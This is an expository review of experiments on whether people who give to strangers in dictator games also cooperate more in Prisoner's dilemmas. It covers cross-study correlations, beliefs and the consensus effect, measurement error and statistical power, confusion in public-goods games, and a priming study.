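People who give at a cost to themselves are somewhat more likely to cooperate, but no single figure describes how much more. In direct comparisons of a dictator gift with a one-shot, simultaneous Prisoner's dilemma, the correlation was 0.56 when the games were a few minutes apart, 0.12 within one survey round and 0.05 after four months. The time between games doesn't explain these differences well, because the Tokyo average was about 0.53 across several months. Differences in how carefully the choices were measured fit the results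 better. The high figures come from participants who had passed a test of the rules or who made many paid decisions, and the lowest come from single choices that were almost never paid. No experiment has varied these conditions while keeping the games the same, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

The larger samples suggest a correlation of about 0.05 to 0.3 between a single giving decision and a single cooperation decision when both are measured without special care. The table's Tokyo average and its description of Blanco and colleagues' game as a Prisoner's dilemma follow from the calculations above.

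| Study | Measure of giving | Measure of cooperation | People | Correlation | One-shot Prisoner's dilemma? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capraro and colleagues | Dictator gift | Transfer multiplied by 2 to 10 | 308 | 0.56 | Yes |
| Blanco and colleagues | Price paid for equality | Contribution to a two-person public good | 61 | 0.13 | Yes, with partial cooperation |
| Blanco and colleagues | Price paid for equality | First move | 61 | 0.04 | Sequential |
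| Blanco and colleagues | Price paid for equality | Second move after cooperation | 61 | 0.34 | Sequential |
| Yamagishi and colleagues | Dictator and other games | Two Prisoner's dilemmas and other games | Not given here | "Strong consistency" | Prisoner's dilemmas included |
| Matsumoto and colleagues | Any one of five games | Any other of the five | 408 | About 0.53 on average | One of the five |
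| Matsumoto and colleagues | Social value orientation slider | Five games combined | 408 | 0.66 | One of the five |
| Reigstad and colleagues, Norway | Dictator gift four months earlier | Yes-or-no choice | 915 | 0.05 | Yes |
| Reigstad and colleagues, Norway | Dictator gift with possible punishment | Yes-or-no choice | 1,026 | 0.12 | Yes |
| Reigstad and colleagues, three other countries | Dictator gift | Contribution to a public good | 1,101 | 0.21 | No |
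| Claessens and colleagues | Dictator gift and other choices | Public good, trust and coordination games | 991 | Mostly 0.08 to 0.29 | Only inside a punishment game |
| Balliet, Parks and Joireman | Social value orientation | Social dilemmas | Many studies | About 0.3 | Among other games |
| Dreber and colleagues, cooperation not an equilibrium | Gave anything as dictator | Share of rounds | 72 | 16 percentage points more | Repeated |
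| Dreber and colleagues, cooperation an equilibrium | Gave anything as dictator | Share of rounds | 168 | 4 percentage points more, not significant | Repeated |

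## Do benevolent people cooperate because they expect others to?

People who give money to a stranger are somewhat more likely to cooperate. The reason may be their beliefs about others rather than a wish for the other player to earn more. A generous person may think that most people are like her, expect the other player to cooperate, and cooperate in return.

This explanation combines the consensus effect with conditional cooperation. The consensus effect is people's tendency to take their own behaviour as evidence about what others will do. Conditional cooperation is a willingness to cooperate if one expects the other player to cooperate too.

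The consensus effect, which psychologists often call "false", doesn't have to be a mistake. Suppose someone thinks the share of people who cooperate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. Her own choice is one observation of how people choose, so she should expect two-thirds of others to cooperate if she would cooperate herself, and one-third if she would defect.

Expecting the other player to cooperate doesn't give a selfish player any reason to cooperate, since defecting pays her more whatever the other player does. So if benevolent people cooperate because they expect others to, they must also have some motive besides money, such as a wish to return cooperation or a dislike of exploiting someone. Their expectations may determine when they act on that motive.

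### Are generous people more optimistic?

On average, prosocial people expect more cooperation from others than individualistic and competitive people do. *Social Value Orientation, Expectations, and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Pletzer, Balliet and colleagues, 2018) pooled 33 studies with 4,793 people and found this difference in all 33, with a median gap of 0.41 standard deviations. With a gap of that size, a randomly chosen prosocial person expects more cooperation than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 61% of the time.

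Pletzer and colleagues also found that expectations explain only part of the link between social value orientation and cooperation. Even individualistic and competitive people were more likely to cooperate when they expected others to. Some of the studies used repeated games, where cooperating can serve a player's own interests. But Balliet and Van Lange pooled studies of trust and cooperation and found that the link between the two was no different in one-shot games than in repeated ones.

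This optimism could also come from experience rather than projection. Harold Kelley and Anthony Stahelski suggested in 1970 that competitive people provoke the people they meet into competing and so conclude that everyone is competitive, while cooperative people meet both kinds. Under either explanation, a person's character shapes her expectations.

People may also decide to cooperate first, then say they expect cooperation because it makes their choice look sensible. If so, expectations should match choices more closely when researchers ask about them after the choice. Pletzer and colleagues analysed 104 studies and found the same correlation whether the question came before or after. This counts against self-justification but doesn't rule it out, because people who are asked first may already have made up their minds.

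### Giving, reasoning and belief in the same students

Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues measured giving, beliefs and cooperation in the same 162 Spanish students. In one session, the students played the dictator game and took a 20-minute, 40-question test of abstract reasoning. About a week later, they played ten one-shot Prisoner's dilemmas with changing partners. The payoffs were T = €28, R = €20, P = €10 and S = €0.

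Before each game, the students guessed whether their partner would cooperate and what percentage of players would. They could earn up to €2 extra for good guesses. The researchers divided the students into four groups, according to whether they were above the median in giving and in reasoning. Each student was paired only with members of the same group, but didn't know this.

A logistic regression on all ten games compared the groups, adjusting for gender, the number of games already played, and the percentage of players each student expected to cooperate. The last column of the table shows what the estimates would mean if a student in the first group had a 20% chance of cooperating.

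| Group | Students | Average gift | Log odds compared with the first group | Chance of cooperating, if 20% in the first group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low giving, low reasoning | 42 | €0.45 | 0 | 20% |
| High giving, low reasoning | 42 | €4.15 | 1.13 | 44% |
| Low giving, high reasoning | 46 | €0.43 | −1.52 | 5% |
| High giving, high reasoning | 32 | €3.52 | −0.24 (not significant) | 16% |

Generous students seem to cooperate more than ungenerous ones whether their reasoning scores are high or low, and students with high scores seem to cooperate less at both levels of generosity. The log odds of cooperating were 1.28 higher for generous students than for ungenerous ones among those with high scores, and 1.13 higher among those with low scores. The 1.28 is less certain because the regression doesn't test it directly. Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues conclude that reasoning ability counteracts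 the effect of altruism, because generous students with high scores cooperated no more than ungenerous students with low scores, but those two groups differ in both generosity and reasoning ability.

A second regression used the exact gifts and test scores instead of the four groups. Each extra euro given raised the log odds of cooperating by 0.20, multiplying the odds by about 1.22. Expecting ten percentage points more cooperation had about the same effect. Each extra correct answer on the reasoning test lowered the log odds by 0.09.

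In the first of three repeated games that followed, each extra correct answer raised the log odds of cooperating by 0.06, so the students with high scores weren't simply less kind. They seem to have noticed that cooperation could pay with a lasting partner but not with a new one each time. The size of a student's gift made no difference to cooperation in any of the repeated games.

Generous students with low reasoning scores were the most optimistic about their partners. In most of the first seven one-shot games, they were significantly more likely than either ungenerous group to expect their partner to cooperate, and their guesses were often wrong. Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues report no similar optimism among generous students with high scores. If those students really did cooperate more than ungenerous students with high scores, optimism is unlikely to be the whole reason.

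In the first game, before anyone could learn from experience, generous students cooperated significantly more than ungenerous ones, and students with high reasoning scores cooperated less. This game is the cleanest test because the pairing could affect the results of later games. Generous students met other generous students, so they were more likely to meet a cooperator and to stay optimistic. Each further game also cut the odds of cooperation by about a third (a drop of 0.41 in the log odds), and in three of the four groups cooperation reached zero at some point between the fifth and ninth games.

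### Why a fixed altruism weight fails

If a person's altruism weight is fixed, anyone who gives in this dictator game should also cooperate in this Prisoner's dilemma, whatever she expects the other player to do, because the cutoff for that weight is 1 for giving and at most 0.56 for cooperating. So the roughly 80% of students who gave something should have cooperated in every game.

Students rarely cooperated while expecting defection. Low givers did so in 1.5% of their decisions and high givers in 2.8%, or about 34 of 1,620 decisions in total. These percentages include decisions by students who expected cooperation, so the rates among students who expected defection must be higher. For example, if high givers expected defection half the time, they cooperated in 5.6% of those cases, while the model predicts 100%.

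The 32 generous students with high reasoning scores are an even clearer counterexample. Each had given a stranger at least €2, yet in at least one of the later games, none of them cooperated.

Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues point out that cooperating with a defector costs €10 and leaves the cooperator with nothing. A student who gave €4 in a dictator game may well refuse to give up €10.

The model can account for this if each extra euro matters less as a person gets richer. Suppose a player's utility is √(own payoff) + a × √(other's payoff). If she gives away €4 of her €10, her a is about 0.82, and she should cooperate in the Prisoner's dilemma if she thinks the other player is at least 33% likely to cooperate. Someone who gives 44 cents would need to be about 95% sure. The revised model therefore makes cooperation depend on what a player expects of the other, and still predicts that generous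 people cooperate more.

But it fails when one player can see what the other has done. In the sequential game with payoffs of £17, £14, £10 and £7, the same €4 giver should cooperate even after the first player has defected. Only four of the 61 London students who played that game cooperated after a defection.

David Levine proposed in 1998 that people care more about those they think are altruistic. A player who sees or expects a defection then puts less weight on the other player's payoff, which explains why she refuses to cooperate. But Levine's model keeps every weight below 1, so it implies that nobody would give up a euro for a stranger to gain a euro, though most of the Spanish students did so.

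A model by Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin does better. In it, people care about their own payoff, the payoff of whichever player is poorer, and the pair's total. Suppose a player puts weights of 0.4, 0.48 and 0.12 on these. The table shows how each choice would change the three amounts and her utility.

| Choice | Own payoff | Poorer player's payoff | Total | Change in utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
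| Letting a stranger who is already ahead gain €1 for free | 0 | 0 | +1 | +0.12 |
| Giving the first euro in the dictator game | −1 | +1 | 0 | +0.08 |
| Cooperating with a cooperator | −8 | +20 | +12 | +7.84 |
| Cooperating with a defector | −10 | −10 | +8 | −7.84 |
| Cooperating after a defection in the sequential game | −3 | −3 | +4 | −2.16 |

This player would set the highest limit in the BT game, give money as a dictator, and cooperate if she thought the other player was at least 50% likely to cooperate. She would defect if she knew the other player had defected. She is generous towards someone with nothing because she cares about the poorer player, but if she cooperated with a defector, she would be the poorer player herself.

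The model still predicts that dictators will give either half or nothing, but many students gave something in between. Assuming that each extra euro matters less than the one before would help with that too.

### What people do when they know how others behave

*Preferences and beliefs in a sequential social dilemma* (Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues, 2014) separated the effect of beliefs from that of preferences. In sessions of ten, 160 London students decided in both roles of a sequential Prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs had the same values as in the earlier London game, but the game ended if the first player defected.

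Each student first decided whether she would return cooperation as the second player, and then whether to cooperate as the first player. The second player doesn't have to guess what the other will do, because she knows that the other has already cooperated. The first player does have to guess, and even a selfish one should cooperate if she thinks there is at least a 3/7 chance (about 43%) that the other will return it. Beliefs therefore probably matter more in this game than in an ordinary Prisoner's dilemma.

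Among 40 students who made only the two choices, those who would return cooperation were more likely to cooperate first (correlation 0.39). Fehr and Schmidt's model predicts a negative correlation if people's beliefs about others don't vary with their own preferences. People with more guilt should be more willing to return cooperation, but they also tend to have more envy, which should make them more afraid of being exploited if they cooperate first.

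Another 60 students chose as second players, guessed how many of the nine others in the room would return cooperation, and then chose as first players. The researchers paid them for accurate guesses. Students who cooperated as first players had guessed 6.2 on average, while those who defected had guessed 2.7. The guesses were also strongly related to what the students had chosen as second players, as the consensus effect predicts. As first players, 50 of the 60 made the choice that would earn them the most money on average if their guesses were right.

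The researchers told the remaining 60 students how many of the nine others had agreed to return cooperation, so these students didn't have to guess. Among students told the same number, those who would return cooperation as second player were about 26 percentage points more likely to cooperate as first player. This suggests that beliefs about others don't explain the whole link between the two choices.

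This difference was just short of conventional significance (p = 0.056). Two other ways of adjusting for the number gave p-values of 0.014 and 0.049. Blanco and colleagues conclude that the link works mainly through beliefs but that preferences also have a direct effect. The evidence for the direct effect is only suggestive, because it comes from 60 students and depends somewhat on the method of adjustment.

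This interpretation also depends on whether the students believed the number they were told. In pilot sessions, announcing it briefly had no significant effect on cooperation, so the researchers explained its meaning more fully in the main experiment. If some students still relied on their own guesses, part of the 26 points may come from what they expected others to do.

The experiment is also limited as a test of benevolence because returning cooperation is a response to a kind act, whereas dictator givers give to a passive stranger. The results show that people who would return cooperation expect more cooperation from others, but don't show that dictator givers do.

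### What controlling for beliefs removes

If benevolence makes people optimistic, a regression that controls for beliefs will understate how well benevolence predicts cooperation. The simplest version of this has two equations:

cooperation = c × benevolence + b × belief

belief = d × benevolence + other influences

A person's benevolence affects her cooperation directly, by c, and through her belief about whether others will cooperate, by bd. Its total effect is c + bd. A researcher who holds that belief fixed measures only the direct effect, c.

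Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues report that, among Spanish students with the same expectations, each extra euro given went with an increase of 0.20 in the log odds of cooperating. Each percentage point of expected cooperation raised the log odds by 0.02. Suppose that each extra euro also went with expecting five percentage points more cooperation, a figure invented for illustration. The path through belief would then add about 0.10, for a total of roughly 0.30. Someone who knew only how much a student had given should use the total to predict her choice.

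If c were zero, benevolent people could still cooperate much more often than others, but only because they were more likely to expect others to cooperate. A researcher who looked only at the estimate that controls for this expectation might conclude that benevolence was irrelevant.

The controlled figure can be too low even as an estimate of c. A stated belief may reveal how strongly someone is inclined to cooperate, especially if the only other measure of that inclination is a yes-or-no choice. Controlling for the belief then removes part of the direct effect as well. Blanco and colleagues suspect that this happened in their experiment. Among the students who had to guess, those who would return cooperation were only 7 points more likely to cooperate first once the researchers controlled for their guesses. Among the students who knew the true number, the difference was 26 points. But both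 estimates are so imprecise that the gap between them could be due to chance.

The controlled figure can also be too high. People's guesses about percentages are rough, so controlling for them doesn't fully remove the effect of belief, and some of what is left may look like a direct effect of generosity. For the Spanish students, it isn't clear which error is larger.

Benevolence and the expectation that others will cooperate may be especially hard to separate if both are aspects of the same trait. In *Personality predicts social preferences* (2011), 67 people played 12 games for real money, twice over two weeks, and answered six questions about what they expected other players to do. Their choices and expectations reflected a single dimension, which the paper calls prosocial orientation.

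Experimenters can avoid the problem by asking for a choice that doesn't depend on what the player expects the other to do, such as the reply to a cooperative first move in the earlier London study. Optimism can't explain why that reply correlated with dictator choices. But we can't tell from the correlation how much of the link between benevolence and cooperation is direct in an ordinary Prisoner's dilemma, where players have to choose without knowing what the other will do.

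## How can the pairing of the two tasks distort the result?

When the same person does a benevolence task and a Prisoner's dilemma, the design of the experiment can make the correlation between her two choices too high or too low. The first choice may influence the second, or one misunderstanding may affect both, so the choices can be related for reasons other than a wish to help. Careless answers can also hide a real relation.

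### Order, consistency and feedback

Someone who has just let a stranger earn a dollar may cooperate in the next game to be consistent, which raises the correlation. She may instead feel that she has done her share and keep her money, which lowers it. Capraro and colleagues always ran the BT game before the Prisoner's dilemma in their benevolence study, so we can't tell from their data whether either happened.

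The online study that found a correlation of 0.56 always ran the Prisoner's dilemma first and the dictator game second. Capraro and colleagues cite the link between the two games as an example of "consistency and contagion effects", though they also take it as evidence of a common motive. Both explanations may be partly right, and a study with a fixed order can't separate them.

The order of the two games made a large difference in an experiment by Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin (2022), reported in *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference*. Participants played a group contribution game twice, once with people and once with computers. Those who started with people contributed an average of 7.1 units out of 20 with people and 5.6 with computers, a gap of 1.5. Those who started with computers contributed 6.2 with people and 6.0 with computers, a gap of 0.2.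 If the researchers had used only one order, their estimate of how much it matters whether a partner is human would have depended heavily on which order they chose.

Randomising the order shows whether doing one task changes the average choice in the other, but people may still copy their first answer to be consistent, whichever task comes first. To prevent this, the experimenter needs to put time or unrelated tasks between the two choices. A separate group that plays only the Prisoner's dilemma would also show whether the benevolence task changes how often people cooperate.

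Telling people the result of the first task creates another problem. A generous person who learns that her partner kept everything may defect in the next game out of disappointment. If experimenters pair people at random, this news is unrelated to her own generosity, so it mostly adds noise and lowers the correlation. If they pair generous people with each other, as in the Spanish experiment, the news can raise the correlation. Experimenters can avoid both effects by withholding all results until the end, as both of these online studies did.

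### Timing, payment and wording

A person's mood and her opinion of the researchers affect both tasks when she does them in one sitting. For example, someone who doubts that the other player exists has little reason to be generous in either task. Running both tasks on the same day therefore tends to raise the correlation between them. Running them on separate days removes much of this effect, but people also change their minds between sessions, and some don't come back.

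An experimenter can measure how much the shared occasion raises the correlation by running both tasks on both days. If giving and cooperation correlate at 0.40 on the same day and at 0.25 across days, the shared occasion adds about 0.15. The cross-day figure is the right one for describing a person's lasting traits, though the same-day figure is the right one for predicting what she will do in the next five minutes.

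If people are paid for both games, someone who gives away $5 as a dictator may then defect to make up for it, which lowers the correlation. The BT game avoids this because every Player 1 keeps the same 10 cents. In other tasks, experimenters can pay for one decision chosen at random, so nobody can use one game to make up for another. But each decision then counts for less, so people may answer carelessly, which also lowers the correlation.

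Similar wording in the two tasks tends to raise the correlation between them, as may have happened in the study with the 0.56 correlation. The BT game and the Prisoner's dilemma looked less alike, because participants picked a number from a list in one and chose "give" or "keep" in the other. But the comprehension questions before each choice may have hinted at the kind option in both tasks. Experimenters could test for this by using neutral labels, such as A and B, for a randomly chosen half of the participants, and by asking the questions only after the choices.

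### When almost everyone is generous

If most people choose the most generous option, the task can't distinguish between them, and the correlation has a ceiling below 1. Suppose a share p of people give in a yes-or-no benevolence task and a smaller share q cooperate. The highest possible correlation is:

√[q(1 − p) / (p(1 − q))]

About 80% of people give in the Benevolence game. If 50% cooperate in the Prisoner's dilemma, the correlation between giving and cooperating can't exceed 0.5, even if every cooperator gives. In the $1 BT game, about 60% set the limit at the full dollar. If we count only them as generous, the maximum correlation is 0.82.

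An odds ratio has no such ceiling, but its estimate is very imprecise when only a few people refuse to give. A better solution is to offer giving at several prices, so that some choices split the participants roughly in half.

### Measurement error

Reliability is how well one choice reflects what a person usually does. It is the share of the variation in a score that comes from lasting differences between people. If the errors are independent, reliability equals the correlation between two measurements of the same thing.

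Suppose benevolence and cooperation truly correlate at 0.5, and both tasks have a reliability of 0.6. Then:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of task 1 × reliability of task 2)

= 0.5 × √(0.6 × 0.6) = 0.30

A researcher would conclude that the two traits share 9% of their variation, when they really share 25%.

Researchers can correct for this by measuring each trait twice. In the example, the two benevolence scores correlate at 0.6, and so do the two cooperation scores. Each benevolence score correlates at 0.30 with each cooperation score. Dividing 0.30 by √(0.6 × 0.6) recovers the true correlation of 0.5.

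In *Experimenting with Measurement Error*, Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv (2019) developed a regression version of this idea. Their method uses one measurement to predict the other and keeps only the predicted part, which excludes errors that occurred in just one of them. It then swaps the two measurements and combines the results. Gillen and colleagues applied their techniques to repeated surveys of Caltech students, who earned money for their choices. They replicated three classic experiments and found that correcting for error changed the results substantially.

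The correction works only if the errors are independent. Li (2025) points out in *Assessing Measurement Error in Linear Instrumental Variables Models* that bias can remain if the error in one measurement is related to the second measurement. If people remember and repeat their first answers, the two benevolence scores might correlate at 0.9 instead of 0.6. If the same happens with cooperation, the corrected correlation is only 0.33, below the true 0.5. If mood affects both tasks and raises the correlation between them from 0.30 to 0.40, dividing by 0.6 gives 0.67, which is too high. Repeating the tasks on different days reduces both problems.

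Correcting for unreliable measurement also widens the confidence interval. The two Norwegian dictator games weren't exact repeats, but suppose the correlation of 0.25 between them is the reliability of both giving and cooperation. The correlation between giving and cooperation then rises from 0.045 to 0.18, and its 95% confidence interval widens from about (−0.02, 0.11) to about (−0.08, 0.44). The Norwegian result is therefore consistent with a moderate relation, but it isn't evidence of one.

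### Too few people

Power is the probability that a study will find a statistically significant result if the relation has a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80%. For a correlation r, the number of people they need is approximately:

n = (2.80 / arctanh r)² + 3

| True correlation, as the tasks measure it | People needed for 80% power |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3,137 |
| 0.1 | 783 |
| 0.2 | 194 |
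| 0.3 | 85 |
| 0.5 | 29 |

The London study with 61 students had 80% power only for correlations of about 0.35 or more. If the true correlation was 0.2, the study had about a 34% chance of a significant result, so its non-significant result is weak evidence against a correlation of that size.

Measurement error makes the problem worse. In the example above, a researcher who expects a correlation of 0.5 might recruit 29 people, but needs 85 because measurement error reduces the correlation between the tasks to 0.30.

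Small samples can also make published correlations too high. With 61 people, a correlation has to be above about 0.25 to be significant. If the true value is 0.2 and journals publish only significant results, every positive estimate they publish will be too large.

### When confusion looks like kindness

Suppose 100 people neither care about anyone else nor understand the tasks. Eighty choose at random in both tasks, and the other 20 press "give" every time. On average, the 80 split evenly among the four combinations of choices, and the 20 all fall in the one where both choices are "give".

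| | Gives in the Prisoner's dilemma | Keeps in the Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Gives in the benevolence task | 40 | 20 |
| Keeps in the benevolence task | 20 | 20 |

Among the 60 apparently benevolent people, 67% cooperate, compared with 50% of the rest. The correlation is about 0.17, which would be statistically significant in a sample of 140 people with the same proportions.

Confusion raises the correlation between the two tasks if people make the same mistake in both, but unrelated mistakes, such as random clicks, lower it. If 30% of people click at random in both tasks and the choices of the other 70% correlate at 0.5, the overall correlation drops to 0.35, assuming each group splits evenly between the two options in each task.

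Comprehension questions can remove people who always press "give" and people who guess at random. In the benevolence study by Capraro and colleagues, the correct answers to the four questions about the Prisoner's dilemma were keep, give, keep and give, so someone who always pressed "give" would have failed, and someone guessing at random would have passed one time in 16. The invented example is therefore a poor explanation for the 2014 result, unless people answered the questions carefully and then stopped paying attention.

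In the study with the 0.56 correlation, however, 31% of people failed the screening. Removing people who click at random should raise the correlation, but the result then applies only to people who are good at screening questions. A researcher who lets everyone continue can report the correlation with and without those who failed, but neither of these studies allows that comparison.

### How much cooperation is confusion?

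Researchers have tested for confusion by having people play with computers, which can't benefit from anyone's generosity. Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016) did this with a public-good game in *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*. People playing with computers fell into the same types as people playing with each other, including conditional cooperators, and how people played with computers correlated with how they played with humans. Those who misunderstood the game tended to contribute more, and passing the standard comprehension questions didn't guarantee that a player understood it.

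In a 2022 experiment, Burton-Chellew and colleagues repeated the test with 845 people. Each participant had 20 units and stated how much she would contribute for every possible average contribution by her three partners, who were humans in one game and computers in the other. The researchers told participants that the computers would contribute random amounts and that only the participant's own earnings were at stake. Even so, 83% contributed something when playing with computers, and the average contribution was 89% of the average with humans. Conditional cooperators made up 76% of participants in the human game and 69% in the computer game. Only 7% of participants cooperated conditionally with humans and gave nothing to computers, which is what a person who understands the game and cares about fairness should do.

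These figures don't prove that 89% of contributions are mistakes, because someone may understand the payoffs and still contribute out of habit or to follow a norm. Burton-Chellew and colleagues accept this possibility, but argue that such habits would also make people's choices in games with humans a poor guide to what they want.

Another objection is that participants may wonder who collects the computers' earnings. *What drives conditional cooperation in public good games?* (Katuščák and Miklánek, 2022) avoided this problem by using only human groups. In one condition, participants could vary their contributions with a random number unrelated to their partners' contributions. Many contributed more when the number was higher. Confusion and anchoring (letting an irrelevant number influence a decision) accounted for about two-thirds of conditional cooperation when the same people went through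 every condition, and for 59% when each condition had different people. Among people who clearly understood the instructions, the share was 45%.

Wang, Li and colleagues replied in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games* (2024) with two experiments that gave participants more training. Participants then contributed significantly more when playing with humans than with computers, and the mix of contributor types also differed. Wang and colleagues concluded that social preferences drive contributions to humans, and suggested that social norms may explain why people still contributed with computers.

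The measured rate of confusion among Wang and colleagues' participants depends on the question. Only 2.5% to 4% failed when asked what someone should contribute to earn the most if the others had put in 30 units. But Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments* that 74% of those in the second experiment failed the question from the 2016 study, which asked whether the amount that earns a player the most depends on what others contribute (it doesn't). People can evidently find the best choice in one case without realising that it is the same in every case. Strømland and colleagues suggest that some participants think their own choice can influence the others' choices in the same round.

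In *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior* (2024), Fosgaard and Wengström added that Wang and colleagues had no comparison group with ordinary instructions, so they couldn't show that the extra training had reduced confusion. Fosgaard and Wengström also noted that people can misjudge what is best for the group as well as for themselves, and that whether the choice is described as giving or taking affects how many do. In *Reply to Strømland et al.* (2024), Wang and colleagues maintained that researchers should minimise confusion instead of using it to explain cooperation.

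Telling people the selfish answer doesn't stop them contributing. Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023), in *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, told 45 Munich students that they would earn the most by contributing nothing, whatever the others did, and explained why. They still contributed 8.0 units out of 20 on average, compared with 9.2 among 48 students with standard instructions. The difference wasn't significant, but with so few students the experiment had 80% power to detect only drops of 3.8 units or more. The explanation also didn't significantly improve scores on the comprehension questions, so it may not have reduced confusion much.

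Some contributions in public-good games are therefore mistakes, probably a substantial share, but researchers still disagree about how large. *Confusion and Learning in the Voluntary Contributions Game* (2012) found that confused players don't necessarily make people look more cooperative than they are.

### Does this apply to a simple Prisoner's dilemma?

Confusion should be less common in a Prisoner's dilemma, which has two options and four outcomes. In the large experiment with computers, participants had to fill in 21 contributions, and giving a separate answer for each case may have led them to think that the answers should differ. A player in a Prisoner's dilemma could still make the same mistake and think that she earns the most by matching the other player's choice.

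In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021) had people play repeated Prisoner's dilemmas against a computer that they knew would cooperate until they defected and then defect for the rest of the game. When there was only a 10% chance of another round, always cooperating earned about 83 points on average and defecting earned about 123. Participants cooperated 9.5% of the time in the first round of these games.

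That is far below the roughly 50% who cooperate with humans in one-shot games, so confusion is unlikely to explain most cooperation in a simple Prisoner's dilemma. But participants played 24 of these repeated games and could learn as they went. People who play only once may make more mistakes, especially online and for a few cents.

Even a 10% rate of confusion could distort a weak correlation. Suppose 10% of people always press "give" and the other 90% are equally likely to give or keep in each task, independently of their choice in the other. The correlation is then about 0.09, close to some of the lower published estimates of the link between giving and cooperation.

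### A better design

A stronger experiment would test the same people in two sessions at least a week apart. In each session, they would make several free and several costly choices that affect a passive stranger, and play a one-shot Prisoner's dilemma with someone new. The researchers would randomise the order of the tasks and the position of the buttons, withhold all results until the end, and pay for one decision per session, with enough money at stake for people to take every choice seriously.

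They would also ask what participants expect the other player to do and pay for accurate guesses. Since the question might affect the choice, half would answer it before playing and half afterwards. Comprehension questions would come last, and nobody would be removed from the study for a wrong answer.

Each person would also play the Prisoner's dilemma with a computer that chooses at random, after learning that nobody receives the computer's earnings. If benevolent people cooperate more with humans but not with the computer, confusion about both tasks is a poor explanation. If they cooperate more with both humans and the computer, they may be confused or following a general rule about giving, and their answers to the comprehension questions would help to show which.

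To detect a correlation of 0.1 with 80% power, the researchers would need about 800 people to finish both sessions. In the Tokyo project, 28% of those who began didn't play all five games. With similar losses, the researchers would have to recruit about 1,100.

Before collecting data, the researchers would publicly register the main measures, the sample size and the rules for excluding people. Otherwise they would have too many ways to find a significant result by chance. Three measures of benevolence, two sessions, and the choices of whether to exclude confused people and whether to control for beliefs make 24 possible analyses. If these were independent and no relation existed, the chance of at least one result significant at the 5% level would be 71%. The real chance would be lower because the analyses overlap, but still well above 5%.

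The researchers could register as their main test whether giving in the first session predicts how much more a person cooperates with a human than with a computer in the second. That difference includes the measurement error in both choices, so they might need more than 800 people, or several rounds with each kind of partner.

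## Does benevolence cause cooperation?

People who are generous to a passive stranger are somewhat more likely to cooperate. To show that benevolence is the cause, an experimenter has to change how much people want to benefit others, change nothing else that affects cooperation, and see whether they then cooperate more.

Comparing people who already differ in benevolence isn't enough to show that benevolence causes cooperation, because they differ in other ways too. In *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science*, Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2018) dropped one experiment from a set of replications for a similar reason. The original researchers had randomly assigned people to think about hard or easy money problems, and found that the hard ones impaired the thinking of poor people more than that of rich people. But they couldn't randomly assign who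 was poor, so Camerer and colleagues concluded that the difference between rich and poor couldn't be interpreted causally without strong assumptions.

Experimenters can't randomly assign people a benevolent character, so they try to make them feel kinder for a few minutes. Even if people then cooperate more, a lasting disposition may not have the same effect. If they don't, the change in feeling may have been too weak to matter.

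The experimenter also needs to know why cooperation changed:

change in cooperation = effect of benevolence × change in benevolence + change through other routes

Suppose a writing task raises people's average altruism weight by 0.1 and their cooperation rate by 10 percentage points. If the task also made people expect more cooperation from others, and that expectation accounts for 6 of the 10 points, benevolence accounts for only 4. Random assignment shows that the task changed cooperation, but not that it did so by making people more benevolent.

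### The 2014 writing experiment

In their third study, Capraro and colleagues used priming, which means asking people to think or write about something to shift a decision they make afterwards. They adapted the method from a 2012 experiment by David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak, who had people write about intuition or careful reasoning before playing a public goods game.

The researchers randomly assigned 300 American Mechanical Turk workers to three groups of about 100. One group read a definition of benevolence as helping someone else at negligible cost to oneself, and wrote a paragraph about a time when acting benevolently had turned out well for them or acting malevolently had turned out badly. Another group read a definition of malevolence and wrote about a time when benevolence had turned out badly for them or malevolence had turned out well. The third group wrote nothing.

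Participants in all three groups then played a one-shot Prisoner's dilemma with essentially the same instructions. Under those instructions, every gift was doubled, which doesn't match the payoffs in the paper's main text.

| Group | What they wrote about | Cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| T5 (positive prime) | Benevolence turning out well, or malevolence badly | 62% |
| T7 (baseline) | Nothing | 58% |
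| T6 (negative prime) | Benevolence turning out badly, or malevolence well | 46% |

The next table compares the groups two at a time. The p-values are from the paper, and the 95% confidence intervals assume 100 people in each group.

| Comparison | Gap in percentage points | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive prime minus negative prime | 16 | 2 to 30 | 0.020 |
| Positive prime minus baseline | 4 | −10 to 18 | 0.530 |
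| Baseline minus negative prime | 12 | −2 to 26 | 0.105 |

Capraro and colleagues conclude that benevolence and cooperation are causally linked. But only the gap between the two primed groups is significant, and 12 of its 16 points lie between the baseline and the negative prime. Writing about benevolence going badly may have made people less likely to cooperate while writing about it going well did nothing, or both primes may have had an effect. The experiment was far too small to settle this, since detecting a rise from 58% to 62% with 80% power would take about 2,350 people in each group.

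If the negative prime, writing about how kindness backfires, made people less benevolent and therefore less cooperative, that would still be evidence that benevolence affects cooperation. But it wouldn't show that encouraging benevolence increases cooperation. Capraro and colleagues raise the possibility that companies could use priming to make employees more cooperative. The relevant comparison for that use is between the positive prime and the baseline, because employees don't normally receive a negative prime.

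The evidence for the 16-point gap isn't strong either. If the three comparisons count equally, the usual correction for multiple tests raises the p-value from 0.020 to 0.06. No correction is needed if the two opposite primes were always the main comparison, but with 100 people per group, a gap still has to reach about 14 points to be significant. If the true gap were 5 points, any significant result in the right direction would be nearly three times the true size or more.

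### What else did the writing change?

The experimenters asked participants for stories in which benevolence or malevolence had a good or bad outcome for the writer. The stories therefore changed how beneficial kindness seemed to the writer, but perhaps not how much the writer cared about others. Someone who has just recalled a favour that a friend returned may expect the other player to cooperate, and cooperate for that reason. An experimenter could reduce this problem by asking for stories in which an act of kindness helped someone else but didn't benefit the writer.

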